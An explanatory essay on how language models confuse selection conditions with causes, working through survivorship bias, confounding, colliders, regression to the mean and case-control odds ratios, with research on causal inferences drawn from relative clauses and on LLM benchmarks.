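# How language models mistake selection conditions for causes, and how to test and correct it

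## What a selection condition is and how it gets mistaken for a cause

A selection condition is a clause or filter that determines which cases a statement covers, such as "among firms that survived" or "of those whom the police stopped". A causal description states what produces an outcome, and so what would change it. The same words can express either, and readers sometimes mistake a selection condition for a cause. Language models make this mistake too. This matters when people ask them for advice, because good advice depends on what would change the outcome.

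A model overcorrects when it rejects a causal claim that the evidence supports. If it answers every causal question with "correlation is not causation", it will never mistake a selection condition for a cause, but it will also deny that striking a match lights it.

### A thousand firms

Suppose 1,000 firms start up in the same year. Of the 900 that follow a bold strategy, 10% survive, and of the 100 that are cautious, 20% survive. A bold firm is therefore half as likely to survive as a cautious one. But that leaves 90 bold survivors and 20 cautious ones, so anyone who looks only at the survivors will see that 82% are bold and may well conclude that a firm should be bold to survive.

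The 82% correctly describes the survivors, most of whom are bold because most firms are bold. But a founder choosing a strategy needs to know whether being bold would make a firm more likely to survive. *Same Evidence, Different Target* (Kong and Li, 2026) calls such evidence "Wrong Target", meaning that it may be valid and informative, but for a different causal question. In one of the paper's examples, two groups of schools follow similar trends in sixth-grade mathematics before one group gets a treatment. That supports a later comparison of their sixth-grade results, but doesn't show whether their ninth-grade mathematics results can be compared in the same way.

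We can check whether boldness helps the firms survive by comparing the share of bold firms among survivors with their share among all firms. Bold firms make up 82% of survivors but 90% of all firms, so they must survive less often than cautious ones. *Success stories cause false beliefs about success* (Lifchits, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) derives this rule from Bayes' theorem and adds that the successes must be a representative sample and that the reader must know the share in the whole population. Stories about successful companies rarely meet either condition.

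The same researchers tested how people make judgments without that figure. They showed some participants five billion-dollar startups, each with a founder who had graduated from college. Others saw the same five companies, each with a co-founder who had dropped out. All 1,317 people in the analysis had correctly answered questions about the bias in what they saw, and all understood that their bet concerned new founders from a representative database. Even so, 87% of those shown graduates bet on a graduate, compared with 32% of those shown dropouts and 47% of those shown no examples. Many participants also offered a causal explanation, such as graduates being persistent or dropouts being more creative, though the experimenters had suggested none. The study tested people, so it bears on language models only indirectly. It is still a reason to be wary of a model's disclaimers, since a response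 can acknowledge that a sample is selective and still draw a conclusion that ignores the selection.

Hand-picked examples are an extreme case, but even a complete list of survivors can mislead. Krakovsky (2004) reports an absurd example that the organisational researcher Jerker Denrell uses in his teaching: all successful executives brush their teeth. More seriously, Denrell argues that risky strategies tend to lead to very high or very low performance and conservative ones to something in between, so a list of top performers will be full of risk-takers even if taking risks doesn't help the average firm. The failed firms that would correct this impression have gone out of business or changed course. Some experts on "best practices" told Denrell they hadn't looked at failures because they were interested in success.

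### Conditioning and intervening

Comparing 10% with 20% is much better than relying on the 82%, but it doesn't yet tell the founder which strategy to choose, because both figures are conditional probabilities. A conditional probability, written P(Y | X), is the probability of Y among the cases where X is true, and looking only at those cases is called conditioning on X. The order matters, since P(survive | bold) is 10% but P(bold | survive) is 82%. An intervention makes X true from outside, regardless of what would otherwise have determined whether X was true. The probability of Y after an intervention is written P(Y | do(X)), and the founder needs to compare P(survive | do(bold)) with P(survive | do(cautious)).

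The two kinds of probability differ when there is a confounder, a common cause that makes two things occur together even though neither causes the other. Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a study in which people with more bookshelves have less gum disease. Richer and better-educated people own more books and also see the dentist more often. The causal diagram has arrows from socioeconomic position to both bookshelves and gum disease, but none between bookshelves and gum disease, so giving people bookshelves would not affect their gum disease.

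The firms could have a diagram of the same shape, with funding in the place of socioeconomic position. Suppose that survival depends on money and not at all on strategy, and that poorly funded firms are more inclined to gamble:

| | Bold | Cautious |
|---|---|---|
| Well funded | 180 firms, 54 survive (30%) | 60 firms, 18 survive (30%) |
| Poorly funded | 720 firms, 36 survive (5%) | 40 firms, 2 survive (5%) |
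| All | 900 firms, 90 survive (10%) | 100 firms, 20 survive (20%) |

The totals are the ones from before. But cautious firms now do better only because 60% of them have money, against 20% of the bold ones. The computer scientist Judea Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, gives the formula for an intervention when a third variable Z affects both X and Y:

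P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, Z) P(Z), summing over the values of Z.

The formula weights the survival rate of bold firms at each level of funding by how common that level is among all firms, and adds the results. Since 24% of firms are well funded, this gives 0.30 × 0.24 + 0.05 × 0.76 = 0.11. The sum is the same for a cautious strategy, so switching strategy would not help this founder, who should raise money instead.

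The formula is reliable only if the diagram behind it is correct. In that diagram, Z can affect X and Y, and X can affect Y. Pearl notes that this diagram has no testable implications, so no amount of data on strategy, funding and survival can show that funding is the only common cause. A researcher has to know that already or run an experiment.

A collider is a common effect of two things, and looking only at cases with that effect can create an association between causes that are otherwise unrelated. In an example from *Inferring Causal Relationships Between Risk Factors and Outcomes*, ear infections and throat infections occur independently of each other, but not among people at an ear, nose and throat clinic. A visitor there without an ear infection is more likely to have a throat infection, since they must have had some reason to come. According to *Causal inference and effect estimation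 using observational data*, failing to condition on a confounder can cause bias, and so can conditioning on a collider.

Selection bias is the gap that a filter creates between the association among the selected cases and the quantity one wants to know. In descriptive epidemiology, as *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains, the term has traditionally meant a sample that doesn't represent the population, whereas in causal inference it means more narrowly that entry into the sample depends on both the exposure and the outcome, or on things associated with them. *When selection becomes selection bias* (Laugesen, Dekkers and colleagues, 2025) stresses that selection in clinical research does not necessarily result in bias. A phrase like "among those who survived" is therefore a reason to check the comparison, but the check may find no bias.

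### Pearl's ladder

Pearl sorts questions by the information needed to answer them, in a hierarchy now often called the ladder of causation. The bottom rung is association. For example, sales records are enough to show that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss.

The middle rung covers questions about interventions, such as what will happen if a shop doubles its price. A randomised trial could answer this, but sales records alone can't, even if they include earlier price rises, because market conditions may have been quite different then.

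The top rung covers counterfactual questions, which are about what would have happened if a case had gone differently. For example, Joe left college after two years and earns a certain salary. What would he earn if he had finished? Even a trial is not enough to answer such questions, because nobody can rerun the lives of the patients who received a drug, this time without it. Answering them requires a model of how the outcome comes about.

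Someone who can answer questions on one rung of the ladder can also answer questions on the rungs below it, but information from a lower rung is not enough by itself to answer a question higher up. The founder's question is on the middle rung. A bankrupt founder who wonders whether caution would have saved the company is asking a question on the top rung.

### Four uses of a clause

So far the selection condition has been easy to spot because it came with numbers. In ordinary prose, a clause like "who did X" can serve at least four purposes, and the grammar doesn't show which. Imagining a change to X can help tell them apart.

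| Sentence | What the clause does | If everyone had attended the training |
|---|---|---|
| Of the employees who skipped the training, 60% work nights. | Restricts the population | The same people would still work nights |
| An employee who skipped the training probably works nights. | Gives evidence about a case | That employee's shift would be the same |
| The employees who skipped the training couldn't operate the new press. | Names a cause | They could have operated it |
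| The manager dismissed the employees who skipped the training. | Gives someone's reason for acting | The manager would have lacked this reason |

The evidential use causes confusion because something can be excellent evidence for an outcome without causing it. Bashir and colleagues mention yellow fingertips, which may well predict gum disease because they are a sign of smoking, which damages the gums. A dentist can use the fingertips to decide which patient to examine first, but a patient who wants healthier gums should stop smoking rather than try to remove the stains.

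A reason for acting is different again, because it depends on what the person acting was thinking. If the manager was looking for a pretext, attendance would not have saved anyone's job. *Pragmatic Competence in LLMs* (Pan and Kehler, 2025) compares "Melissa detests the children who are arrogant and rude" with "Melissa detests the children who live in La Jolla". The two sentences have the same structure, but readers take the rudeness as Melissa's reason and the address as only identifying the children. Linguists call such an unstated causal link an eliciture. The inference is often right, and a model has to be able to draw it to interpret text well.

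### The names researchers use

Mistaking a selection condition for a cause has no settled name, and few studies test for it directly. Most of the evidence comes from related topics, and how well it applies depends on the topic.

Rung collapse is the most similar concept. *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (Chang and Geng, 2026) defines it as answering a question from one rung of the ladder with reasoning from a lower one, for instance using P(Y | X) where the question calls for P(Y | do(X)). In the example of the 1,000 firms, however, that substitution would lead a model to advise caution, because 10% of bold firms survive and 20% of cautious ones do. To advise boldness, a model must also mistake P(bold | survive) for P(survive | bold), and it could do that even if it did well on tests of rung collapse. *CausalT5k* (Geng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) is more directly relevant. It is a collection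 of test cases for language models, and its ten types of trap include selection bias and survivorship bias.

Psychologists study causal illusions, in which people see a causal link between unrelated things. *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025) applies their standard task, contingency judgment, to language models. The subject goes through cases with and without a supposed cause and judges how far that cause produces the outcome. In a null contingency, the outcome is equally frequent either way, so the right judgment is that the supposed cause does nothing. No filter hides the failures in this task, so it is related evidence at best. Work on pragmatic inference, such as Pan and Kehler's, bears directly on how models read a clause but has little to do with how they handle a statistic.

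*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) uses the term "causal caution" for a desired behaviour: withholding a causal judgment, and explaining why, when a correlation doesn't warrant one. To qualify, an answer must acknowledge that the evidence is insufficient, name a specific obstacle such as confounding or selection bias, and propose a helpful next step, such as an experiment. The second requirement matters most, because a model can meet the first with a stock warning, without examining the case.

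### Overcorrection

This kind of caution is right only when the evidence is too weak. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) reports that language models repeatedly accept invalid causal claims and reject valid ones. Geng and colleagues call the second error the Skepticism Trap, and warn that overall accuracy can hide it because answering no is often a safe default. In one of their cases, somebody strikes a match, friction creates heat, and the match lights. Asked whether striking the match caused it to light, Claude 3.5 Haiku, an older model, answered no and called the claim "an oversimplification" because oxygen and the composition of the match head were also necessary. Both were necessary, but without the strike there would have been no flame, and that is what people ordinarily mean by a cause.

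Sound evidence can also contain selection conditions, so rejecting every causal claim that involves one would be an overcorrection. Suppose a lottery gives grants to half of the 1,000 firms that apply, and 20% of the winners survive, compared with 10% of the losers. "The firms that won" is a selection condition. But because chance alone decided who won, the two groups were alike on average in funding, strategy and everything else before the draw, so Geng and colleagues list lottery assignment among their valid causal designs. If a founder asks whether the grant helps firms like these survive, the answer is yes.

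## Telling whether a clause selects, explains or does both

"The boss fired the employee who is always late" and "The boss fired the employee who is from Philadelphia" have the same grammar. In each, the "who" clause identifies the employee. But most readers will also infer from the first sentence that the employee was fired for being late, though the speaker doesn't say so. This inference is an eliciture, a term Cohen and Kehler introduced in *Conversational Eliciture* (2021).

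The clause about lateness both selects an employee and suggests a reason, so showing that a clause selects doesn't rule out that it also explains. Most clauses that select do not explain, however. Cohen and Kehler describe those that suggest a cause as a small minority, though they give no count. A clause can also suggest a reason without selecting anyone, as in "The current CEO of IBM, who embezzled money, was just fired". IBM has only one chief executive, so the clause isn't needed to identify the person, and the commas mark this.

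In a small experiment testing the inference, 17 people read sentences about events such as a firing and wrote a follow-on sentence for each. The follow-on sentences explained the event 38.9% of the time when the clause contained a plausible reason, such as embezzling money, and 75.4% of the time when the clause was neutral, such as being hired in 2002. The first figure is lower because people who had already inferred a reason had less need to supply one.

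### Why it is not an ordinary implicature

An implicature, in the philosopher Paul Grice's sense, is something a speaker conveys without saying it. The hearer works it out by assuming that the speaker is being cooperative. For example, "Some students got an A" suggests that not all of them did, because a helpful speaker who knew that they all had would have said so. On Cohen and Kehler's reading of Grice, the hearer looks for an extra meaning because the speaker would be unhelpful if they meant only the literal one.

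That doesn't happen with the late employee. The clause already helps the hearer by identifying her, just as "who has red hair" would, and nobody infers that someone was fired for having red hair. The inference doesn't come from unnecessary words either, since "the employee who has red hair, a beard, and glasses" is longer and still suggests no reason for the firing.

Cohen and Kehler think that people interpret the sentence as they interpret events. Someone who sees a habitually late shop assistant arrive late again, and then sees the manager fire him, will probably connect the lateness to the firing. If a customer asks the assistant for directions instead, there is no connection to make. Readers need to find a connection between separate sentences, so "The employee broke his leg. He likes plums" is baffling. "The employee who likes plums broke his leg" is fine because the connection is optional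 within a sentence, and readers make it when their knowledge of the world suggests one.

That knowledge concerns the whole situation, so a list of causal-sounding words won't identify elicitures. "A drunk pilot was arrested" suggests that the pilot was flying drunk or about to. The suggestion disappears if the sentence is about a drunk rapper being arrested or a drunk pilot playing golf. Cohen and Kehler accept that their account can't predict every case. Saying that a boss fired an employee "who looks like Justin Bieber" normally suggests no reason for the firing, but it might if the boss is a protective father whose daughter works at the company and adores Bieber.

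The hearer infers the causal link in addition to what the speaker stated, so the speaker can cancel it without contradiction: "The boss fired the employee who is always late, but the lateness isn't why." Implicatures can be cancelled too, so this test doesn't separate them from elicitures. An earlier paper that Kehler co-wrote described the inference as having the hallmarks of an implicature, partly because it can be cancelled. The label matters little for judging a model's answer, because on either view the speaker has suggested a cause without stating one.

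### Verbs that make readers expect a reason

Implicit-causality verbs lead readers to expect an explanation and to expect it to be about a particular person. If John detests Mary, the reason is probably something about Mary, whereas if John annoys Mary, it is probably something about John. "John babysits Mary" doesn't create such a strong expectation.

The earlier paper, *Anticipating explanations in relative clause processing* (Rohde, Levy and Kehler, 2011), used these verbs to test how soon readers look for a reason. In openings such as "John detests the children of the musician who...", the clause could describe either the children or the musician. English readers usually attach such a clause to the nearer noun, here the musician. But if "detests" makes them expect a reason that concerns the people John detests, they should attach the clause to the children more often.

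In the first experiment, 52 students each completed 21 sentences, some with an implicit-causality verb and some without. Their clauses gave a reason 63.9% of the time after implicit-causality verbs, such as "detest", and 11.0% after other verbs, such as "babysit". They attached the clause to the farther noun 50.6% of the time after implicit-causality verbs and 36.5% after the others.

In the second experiment, 58 people read sentences by pressing a button to reveal each piece. The verb "is" or "are" showed whether the clause described the musician or the children. In sentences with "detests", people read the word after that verb faster when the clause described the farther noun (430 milliseconds, against 474 for the nearer one). In sentences with "babysits", they read it faster when the clause described the nearer noun (463 against 501). They had not yet reached "arrogant and rude", so they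 were anticipating a reason.

The verb is only a rough guide, though. Reasons appeared in 46.2% of completions for "watch", which earlier researchers had classed as having no implicit causality, but in only 26.7% for "like" and 22.7% for "value", which were thought to have it.

Readers expect a reason less strongly when a clause has already given one. In *Expectations from relative clauses*, Hoek, Rohde and colleagues (2021) tracked the eyes of 75 people reading about Diane, who fired a man "who was embezzling money" or "who was here last month". The sentence then continued with "because" or "and so". Readers spent less time on the word after "because" than on the word after "and so", but the difference was only 44 milliseconds when the clause gave a reason for the firing, compared with 90 when it didn't.

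Small changes in wording also affect whether readers see a cause. In *Form and function*, Rohde, Tyler and Carlson (2017) studied sentences such as one where a newspaper reports "that a new mayor was elected and there was a riot". Adding a second "that" before "there was a riot" made readers less likely to think the first event had caused the second. Anyone rewording a prompt to test a model should therefore check whether even a seemingly minor change has altered the causal reading.

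### Whether language models draw the inference

Even fairly old models have learned which person an implicit-causality verb implies is the cause. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT and Vicuna completed sentences in which "because" followed the verb. After verbs like "scare", which place the reason with the subject, ChatGPT almost never continued with a pronoun for the object. After verbs that place the reason with the object, it did so 95% of the time, and Vicuna was almost as consistent. Other models did less well. *Implicit Causality-biases in humans and LLMs* (2025) found that, of the models it compared, only the largest monolingual model, a German one, had more human-like expectations about whom an explanation would mention. But "because" marks what follows as a reason, so these results don't show whether a model will infer a reason from a clause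 that merely describes someone.

Pan and Kehler (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Recognize and Utilize Non-Mandated Pragmatic Enrichments?*, tested that directly. They wrote 60 sets of four sentences, 240 in all, by combining two kinds of verb with two kinds of clause. Only one of the four combinations should suggest a reason for what Melissa feels or does:

| | "who are arrogant and rude" | "who live in La Jolla" |
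|---|---|---|
| "Melissa detests the children..." | Suggests a reason | No reason |
| "Melissa babysits the children..." | No reason | No reason |

The researchers asked three GPT models a question about each sentence, such as "Does this sentence explain why Melissa detests the children?" A yes counted only if the model also gave an explanation that matched the clause. GPT-4 and GPT-4o found an explanation almost exclusively in the combination that should suggest one. GPT-3.5 Turbo also found one most often there, but it gave explanations for the other combinations too, mostly by treating a clause as a reason when the researchers had intended none. This error is the study's closest match to mistaking a selection condition for a cause.

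Pan and Kehler tested five open models, whose word probabilities researchers can inspect, by adding ", and I don't know why." to every sentence. Those words are odd after a clause that gives the reason, so a model that has inferred the reason should assign them a lower probability. All four Llama 3.2 models did. After "detests", the ending's log probability was 0.59 to 1.08 lower when the clause described the children as rude than when it said they were from La Jolla. If these are natural logarithms, the ending was roughly half to a third as probable. GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, showed no reliable difference between the clauses, and the verbs had the opposite effect from the one predicted.

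A second experiment used the ambiguous sentences about the children of the musician. The models had to choose between "is" and "are", or assign probabilities to them, before seeing the rest of the clause. GPT-4 and the Llama models leaned more towards the farther noun after verbs like "detest" than after verbs like "babysit". GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and GPT-2 showed no significant difference. GPT-4o had done very well when asked directly about reasons, so it may have failed partly because this task requires a model to reason about grammar. A follow-up, *Investigating the use of pragmatic inferences* (Pan and Kehler, 2025), reported that the Llama models still strongly preferred the nearer noun even after "detest", whereas people had been about evenly divided.

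The models might only be associating certain words. Pan and Kehler reply that neither the verb nor the clause alone can account for the results, because each also appears in a combination that produces a different response. They are right, but "detest" and "rude" might still appear together often enough in ordinary text to produce the pattern. The experiment with "is" and "are" is better evidence against word association, at least for the models that passed it, because no words like "rude" had yet appeared in their input.

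The study has two larger limitations for judging a current model. First, its newest models date from 2024, and no one appears to have published a replication on the models of 2026. Second, a model does well on the sentences by inferring a plausible reason. None of them has a plausible reason that the context rules out, so the results don't show whether a model would refrain from inferring a reason when it should. Pan and Kehler also had no human answers to the same questions, so it's hard to say how much over-generation is more than a person would produce.

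### When the causal reading is right

Speakers often intend listeners to infer a cause, so GPT-2's failure to do so made its interpretations less accurate, not more careful. Cohen and Kehler give an example in which the inference seems to affect whether a statement is true. A union leader warns that if the company fires an employee who comes in late, the union will complain. The company then fires a late employee for embezzlement, and the union does nothing. People could still judge the warning true, because they take it to be about employees fired for lateness. A model that missed this inference would wrongly apply the warning to the embezzlement case.

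*A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) raises a similar concern about comprehension tests. It finds that people and weaker models both have particular trouble with questions where an inference may be appropriate, and attributes this to a shared sensitivity to what speakers mean. A test that marked every causal reading as an error would therefore penalise models for understanding what speakers mean.

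A speaker may suggest a cause that the evidence doesn't support. A model asked why the speaker thinks the boss fired the employee should answer that she was always late, but if asked whether lateness really was the cause, it should consider how the speaker would know. A colleague who attended the meeting may well know the reason, so the suggestion is some evidence. Someone who compiled a table of dismissals may know only who was late and who was dismissed, in which case a causal suggestion in the accompanying text adds no evidence to the figures. A model that reports that suggestion when the user asked what the figures show is answering an easier question in place of the one asked, which is called attribute substitution.

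The difference is especially important in statistical writing, which uses the same clauses to define groups. Someone who writes "Patients who took the drug recovered sooner" may only be identifying the patients, not crediting the drug. The sentence may still suggest a cause, since Cohen and Kehler think people draw these inferences automatically, even when they have no interest in the reason. But they predict that the inference will often weaken when the hearer knows that a description is the only way to identify someone. That is the usual situation in a statistical report, where patients are unnamed and the writer has to identify them by description.

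None of the experiments above tested this prediction on statistical sentences. *Comparing Human and Large Language Model Interpretation of Implicit Information* (2026) provides some indirect support. It compared two models with people on extracting unstated information from text. People became more cautious about inferences in short, factual passages. The models were more cautious than people in passages rich in social detail, which is a reason not to assume that models always infer too much. Neither result concerns statistics about causes.

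The causal reading may be correct if the patients who took the drug were chosen at random, like the firms that won the grant lottery. The sentence would be the same if the patients had decided for themselves whether to take it, so a model has to look at how they came to be in each group.

### Five checks on a sentence

Paraphrasing the clause, denying the causal link and swapping the clause show what a reader would take the sentence to suggest. Checking the time order and imagining an intervention are about what happened in the world, and often require information that isn't in the sentence. Each check can give the wrong answer, so it is best to try all of them.

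The first test is to rewrite the sentence with "because". Changing "The boss fired the employee who is always late" to "The boss fired the employee because she is always late" preserves what most readers took from the original. The same change to "The boss fired the employee who is from Philadelphia" adds a new accusation. Rohde and colleagues gave their annotators this paraphrase to help them decide whether a clause supplied a reason. The test can mislead, since "because" sometimes introduces evidence instead of a cause. "The lawns that are wet this morning got rain overnight" becomes "The lawns got rain overnight, because they are wet this morning", which sounds acceptable even though wet grass doesn't cause rain.

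The next check is to deny the causal link. Adding "but the lateness isn't why" to "The boss fired the employee for being late" creates a contradiction, because the speaker has already stated the cause. Adding it to "The boss fired the employee who is always late" is consistent and informative, which means that the speaker suggested a cause without stating it. With "who is from Philadelphia", a similar denial is consistent but puzzling, because few hearers would have suspected a connection. A consistent denial can still be false, as in "People who smoke get lung cancer more often, but smoking isn't why". A model that rejected the causal claim because its denial was consistent would be overcorrecting.

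Replacing a clause with an irrelevant one shows how much of the apparent reason comes from the original clause's content. Hoek and colleagues contrast a teacher who scolded a student "who was late" with one who scolded a student "who sat by the window". The grammar and the verb are the same, but only the first clause suggests why the teacher scolded the student. Tests that pair two nearly identical prompts use the same idea. It is difficult to find a clause that really is irrelevant. If the window was broken and the teacher had told everyone to keep away from it, sitting there could be why she scolded the student.

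Time order can rule out some causes. If the boss fired "the employee who now works for a competitor", and she took the new job after leaving, the job can't be why he fired her. This check depends on when things happened, not just on the order of the words. "The injured dog was hit by a car", an example discussed in Yao's (2025) *Causal Inferences and Expectations in Discourse Processing*, can mean that the car caused the injury, even though the sentence mentions the injury first. Yao finds that readers make such causal links later and less reliably within a clause than between clauses.

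Plans can make this check misleading. Suppose a company dismissed the workers who were going to strike the following month. The strike would have come after the dismissals, but the company already expected it and dismissed the workers for that reason. An event can also come before another without causing it. *ExpliCa* (2025), a test of explicit causal reasoning, found that seven models often confused temporal relations with causal ones, and even the best struggled to reach 80% accuracy. The order in which events were mentioned also strongly affected the models' answers.

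The last check is to imagine an intervention that makes the clause true. Suppose a new bus timetable made a punctual employee late every day. If the boss would then fire her, lateness affects who loses a job. This check is the most useful one for giving advice, but it can mislead about someone's reasons. Perhaps the boss fires late employees because he thinks they are lazy, and forgives anyone who can blame the bus. The new timetable would then lead to no firings, even though lateness was his reason for firing the employee in the original sentence.

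The checks can also disagree, as they do for "Customers who phoned support were twice as likely to cancel." A paraphrase with "because" is possible, since a long wait on hold might drive customers away. Denying a causal link is consistent and informative. Swapping in "who paid by card" is less helpful than with the student by the window, because a twofold difference makes readers look for a reason whatever the clause says. The calls came before the cancellations, but some customers may have phoned to cancel.

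Suppose the company prompted randomly chosen customers to phone. If a faulty product makes people both phone and cancel, the extra calls might not affect cancellations, and closing the phone line wouldn't reduce them either. The company could run that experiment, or compare customers who had the same fault but differed in whether they phoned.

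## Calculating what selection does to an association

A reader who has recognised a selection condition still needs to know how far it has distorted the figures. They can start by naming the outcome Y, the supposed cause X and the selection variable S, which is 1 for cases that get into the data and 0 for the rest. They then draw a causal diagram with an arrow into S from everything that affects a case's chance of getting in. The data give P(Y | X, S=1), the probability of the outcome among selected cases with a given value of X. Advice depends on P(Y | do(X)), the probability of the outcome if X were set to that value, so the reader then compares the two and checks whether the causal figure can be calculated from the data.

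*Recovering from Selection Bias in Causal and Statistical Inference* (Bareinboim, Tian and Pearl, 2014) gives the example of a study of whether a training programme raises earnings. X is the programme, Y is earnings and S is whether someone reports their earnings. People with higher incomes report them more often, so an arrow runs from Y to S. Surveying more people won't remove the bias, because high earners will be over-represented among the extra reports too.

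The arrows into S can also come from causes of X and Y. Hernán, Hernández-Díaz and Robins (2004), in *A Structural Approach to Selection Bias*, imagine a study of firefighters to test whether physical activity prevents heart disease. Suppose it doesn't. People who enjoy physical activity are more likely to be active and to become firefighters. Parents' socioeconomic position also affects whether someone becomes a firefighter and, through childhood diet, their risk of heart disease. Among firefighters, activity and heart disease will therefore be associated. The researchers can remove this association by comparing firefighters whose parents had similar socioeconomic positions, but only if they collected that information.

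### Berkson's paradox

Suppose 20% of children are musical, 20% are athletic, and the traits are independent. A school admits every child who has at least one. Of 1,000 children, 40 have both traits, 160 are only musical, 160 are only athletic and 640 are neither, so the school admits 360.

Of the school's 200 athletes, 40 (20%) are musical. All 160 pupils who aren't athletic are musical, since otherwise the school wouldn't have admitted them. Making a child athletic would not change the child's chance of being musical, so P(musical | do(athletic)) and P(musical | do(not athletic)) are both 20%. But someone who saw only the school's pupils might conclude that sport leaves no time for music.

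This is Berkson's paradox, named after Joseph Berkson, who pointed out in 1946 that two unrelated diseases can be associated among hospital patients if both lead to admission. Police stops can select people in a similar way. Selecting on a consequence of the collider has a similar effect. In an example from Hernán and colleagues, a gene variant and smoking both cause heart disease, which doctors treat with a diuretic. The variant and smoking will then be associated among people who take the diuretic, even if a researcher never looks at who has heart disease.

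The diagram shows that an association may appear, but not its size or direction, which depend on how the traits combine to affect admission. In the table, the 1,000 children stay the same and only the school's rule changes.

| Chance of admission with neither trait, one, or both | Musical among admitted athletes | Musical among other pupils |
|---|---|---|
| 0%, 100%, 100% | 20% | 100% |
| 20%, 30%, 40% | 25% | 27% |
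| 10%, 30%, 90% | 43% | 43% |
| 10%, 10%, 90% | 69% | 20% |

When the school mostly wants children with both traits, as in the last row, athletes seem more musical than other pupils. In the third row, each trait triples a child's chance of admission, and the traits remain independent among admitted children. But they are associated among rejected children, where 3% of athletes are musical, compared with 16% of the others. Hernán and colleagues note that selecting on a common effect always links its causes within at least one level of that effect, but not necessarily within every level.

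The second row shows that a collider may cause only slight bias, but it would be wrong to assume this without checking. In *Collider scope*, Munafò, Tilling and colleagues (2017) argue against a common assumption that unrepresentative samples distort estimates of how common something is but have little effect on associations. Selection may even reverse an association. Some researchers have suggested that collider bias explains why obesity often appears to go with lower mortality among people with chronic diseases, although it goes with higher mortality in the population as a whole.

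### Regression to the mean

Selection can also mislead when nobody compares two groups. Suppose a school tutors pupils who scored 2 standard deviations below average on a test. (The standard deviation measures how spread out the scores are.) After the tutoring, they take a similar test and score higher.

Pupils tutored because they scored low on a first test would probably have scored higher on a second test anyway, because of regression to the mean. If the two tests have the same average and spread, and a straight line describes the relation between them, a pupil's expected second score, in standard deviations from the average, is the first score multiplied by the correlation. With a correlation of 0.6, a pupil who first scored −2 has an expected second score of 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, a rise of 0.8 standard deviations without any tutoring.

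It happens because a score reflects both lasting ability and temporary influences, such as a headache or a lucky guess. Pupils with very low scores tend to have low ability, but many also had a bad day and are unlikely to have an equally bad one next time. For the same reason, pupils who scored 2 standard deviations above average will fall to 1.2 above, so a prize for the top scorers would seem to make them worse.

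The average score after tutoring may be accurate, but it is a mistake to treat the first score as what the pupils would have achieved without tutoring. If the tutored pupils average −0.9 on the second test, tutoring has raised their scores by 0.3 standard deviations, not 1.1. Dismissing the whole improvement as regression to the mean would be an overcorrection.

The expected rise depends on the correlation and the cut-off. With a correlation of 0.9, pupils at −2 would gain only 0.2. If scores follow a bell curve and the school tutors everyone below −2, not just those close to it, the group starts at an average of −2.37 and will gain about 0.95 at a correlation of 0.6.

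The school could avoid these calculations by tutoring a random half of the low scorers. Both halves would regress by the same amount on average, so the difference between them would be the effect of tutoring. Alternatively, the school could test the low scorers again before tutoring starts and measure progress from that second score. This works if luck on one test is independent of luck on the next, and if practice doesn't raise scores.

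### Sampling by outcome

Doctors studying a rare disease often include every patient they can find but only a fraction of the healthy people. This is outcome-dependent sampling, and a study that uses it is called a case-control study. In the next table, half of 2,000 people have had some exposure. The study keeps all the cases and a tenth of the non-cases.

| | Everyone | Selected |
|---|---|---|
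| Exposed | 100 cases, 900 non-cases | 100 cases, 90 non-cases |
| Unexposed | 50 cases, 950 non-cases | 50 cases, 95 non-cases |
| Risk if exposed | 10% | 53% |
| Risk if unexposed | 5% | 34% |
| Risk difference | 5 points | 18 points |
| Risk ratio | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio | 2.11 | 2.11 |

The selection makes both risks far too high. It increases the risk difference and reduces the risk ratio, but it doesn't change the odds ratio. The odds of an outcome are the number of cases divided by the number of non-cases, and the odds ratio is the odds in one group divided by the odds in the other. Here it is (100/900) ÷ (50/950) = 2.11. Keeping only a tenth of the non-cases multiplies the odds in both groups by ten, so their ratio stays the same.

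A model would be wrong to tell an exposed person that their risk is 53%, because that figure describes the sample rather than people like them. Rejecting the whole study because it selected people by outcome would be an overcorrection, since the odds ratio is sound. The odds ratio is also close to the risk ratio of 2.0, as it usually is when an outcome is rare. Whether it measures a causal effect depends on whether there are confounders, as it would if the study had kept everyone.

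The odds ratio isn't always safe, however. Gkatzionis, Seaman and colleagues (2025), in *Relationship between collider bias and interactions on the log-additive scale*, show that selection multiplies it by a factor that depends on how exposure and outcome interact in their effect on selection. When each is simply present or absent, the calculation needs only the chances of selection for the four groups:

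factor = (exposed cases × unexposed non-cases) ÷ (exposed non-cases × unexposed cases)

In the case-control study, this factor is (1 × 0.1) ÷ (0.1 × 1) = 1, so the odds ratio doesn't change. The factor is also 1 for the school where each trait triples the chance of admission. But if the case-control study had kept only a twentieth of the exposed non-cases, the factor would be 2, and the odds ratio would rise to 4.22.

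Researchers can make this mistake without realising that exposure affects whom they select. Hernán and colleagues describe a study of whether oestrogen treatment after menopause affects the risk of heart attack. The researchers choose many of the women without heart attacks from women with hip fractures. Oestrogen protects against hip fractures, so these women are less likely to have taken it. Women with heart attacks will therefore seem to have taken oestrogen unusually often, even if it has no effect on the heart.

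The risks can sometimes be calculated from the odds ratio. Bareinboim and Pearl (2011), in *Controlling Selection Bias in Causal Inference*, report that knowing P(X), the share of the population with the exposure, is enough to recover the risk ratio and the risk difference. In the example, 66.7% of the cases, 48.6% of the non-cases and 50% of the whole population were exposed. Cases must therefore make up 7.5% of the population, because 0.667 × 0.075 + 0.486 × 0.925 = 0.50. The risk for exposed people is then 0.667 × 0.075 ÷ 0.50 = 10%.

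That calculation needs an accurate figure for P(X). Someone who believed that 51% of the population was exposed would get a risk of 17% instead of 10%. If the researchers reported the study's design, it would be easier to use that and multiply the non-cases by ten.

### Selections that do no harm

*Non-random selection with and without bias due to selecting on an exposure* stresses that whether selection causes bias depends on both the causal structure and the quantity being estimated. Suppose the study of 2,000 people had kept everyone who was exposed and a tenth of those who weren't, regardless of who became ill. It would have 100 cases among 1,000 exposed people and 5 among 100 unexposed people. The risks would still be 10% and 5%, so the selection wouldn't bias a comparison of them. But the study would overstate how common the disease is, because cases would make up 9.5% of the sample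 and only 7.5% of the population.

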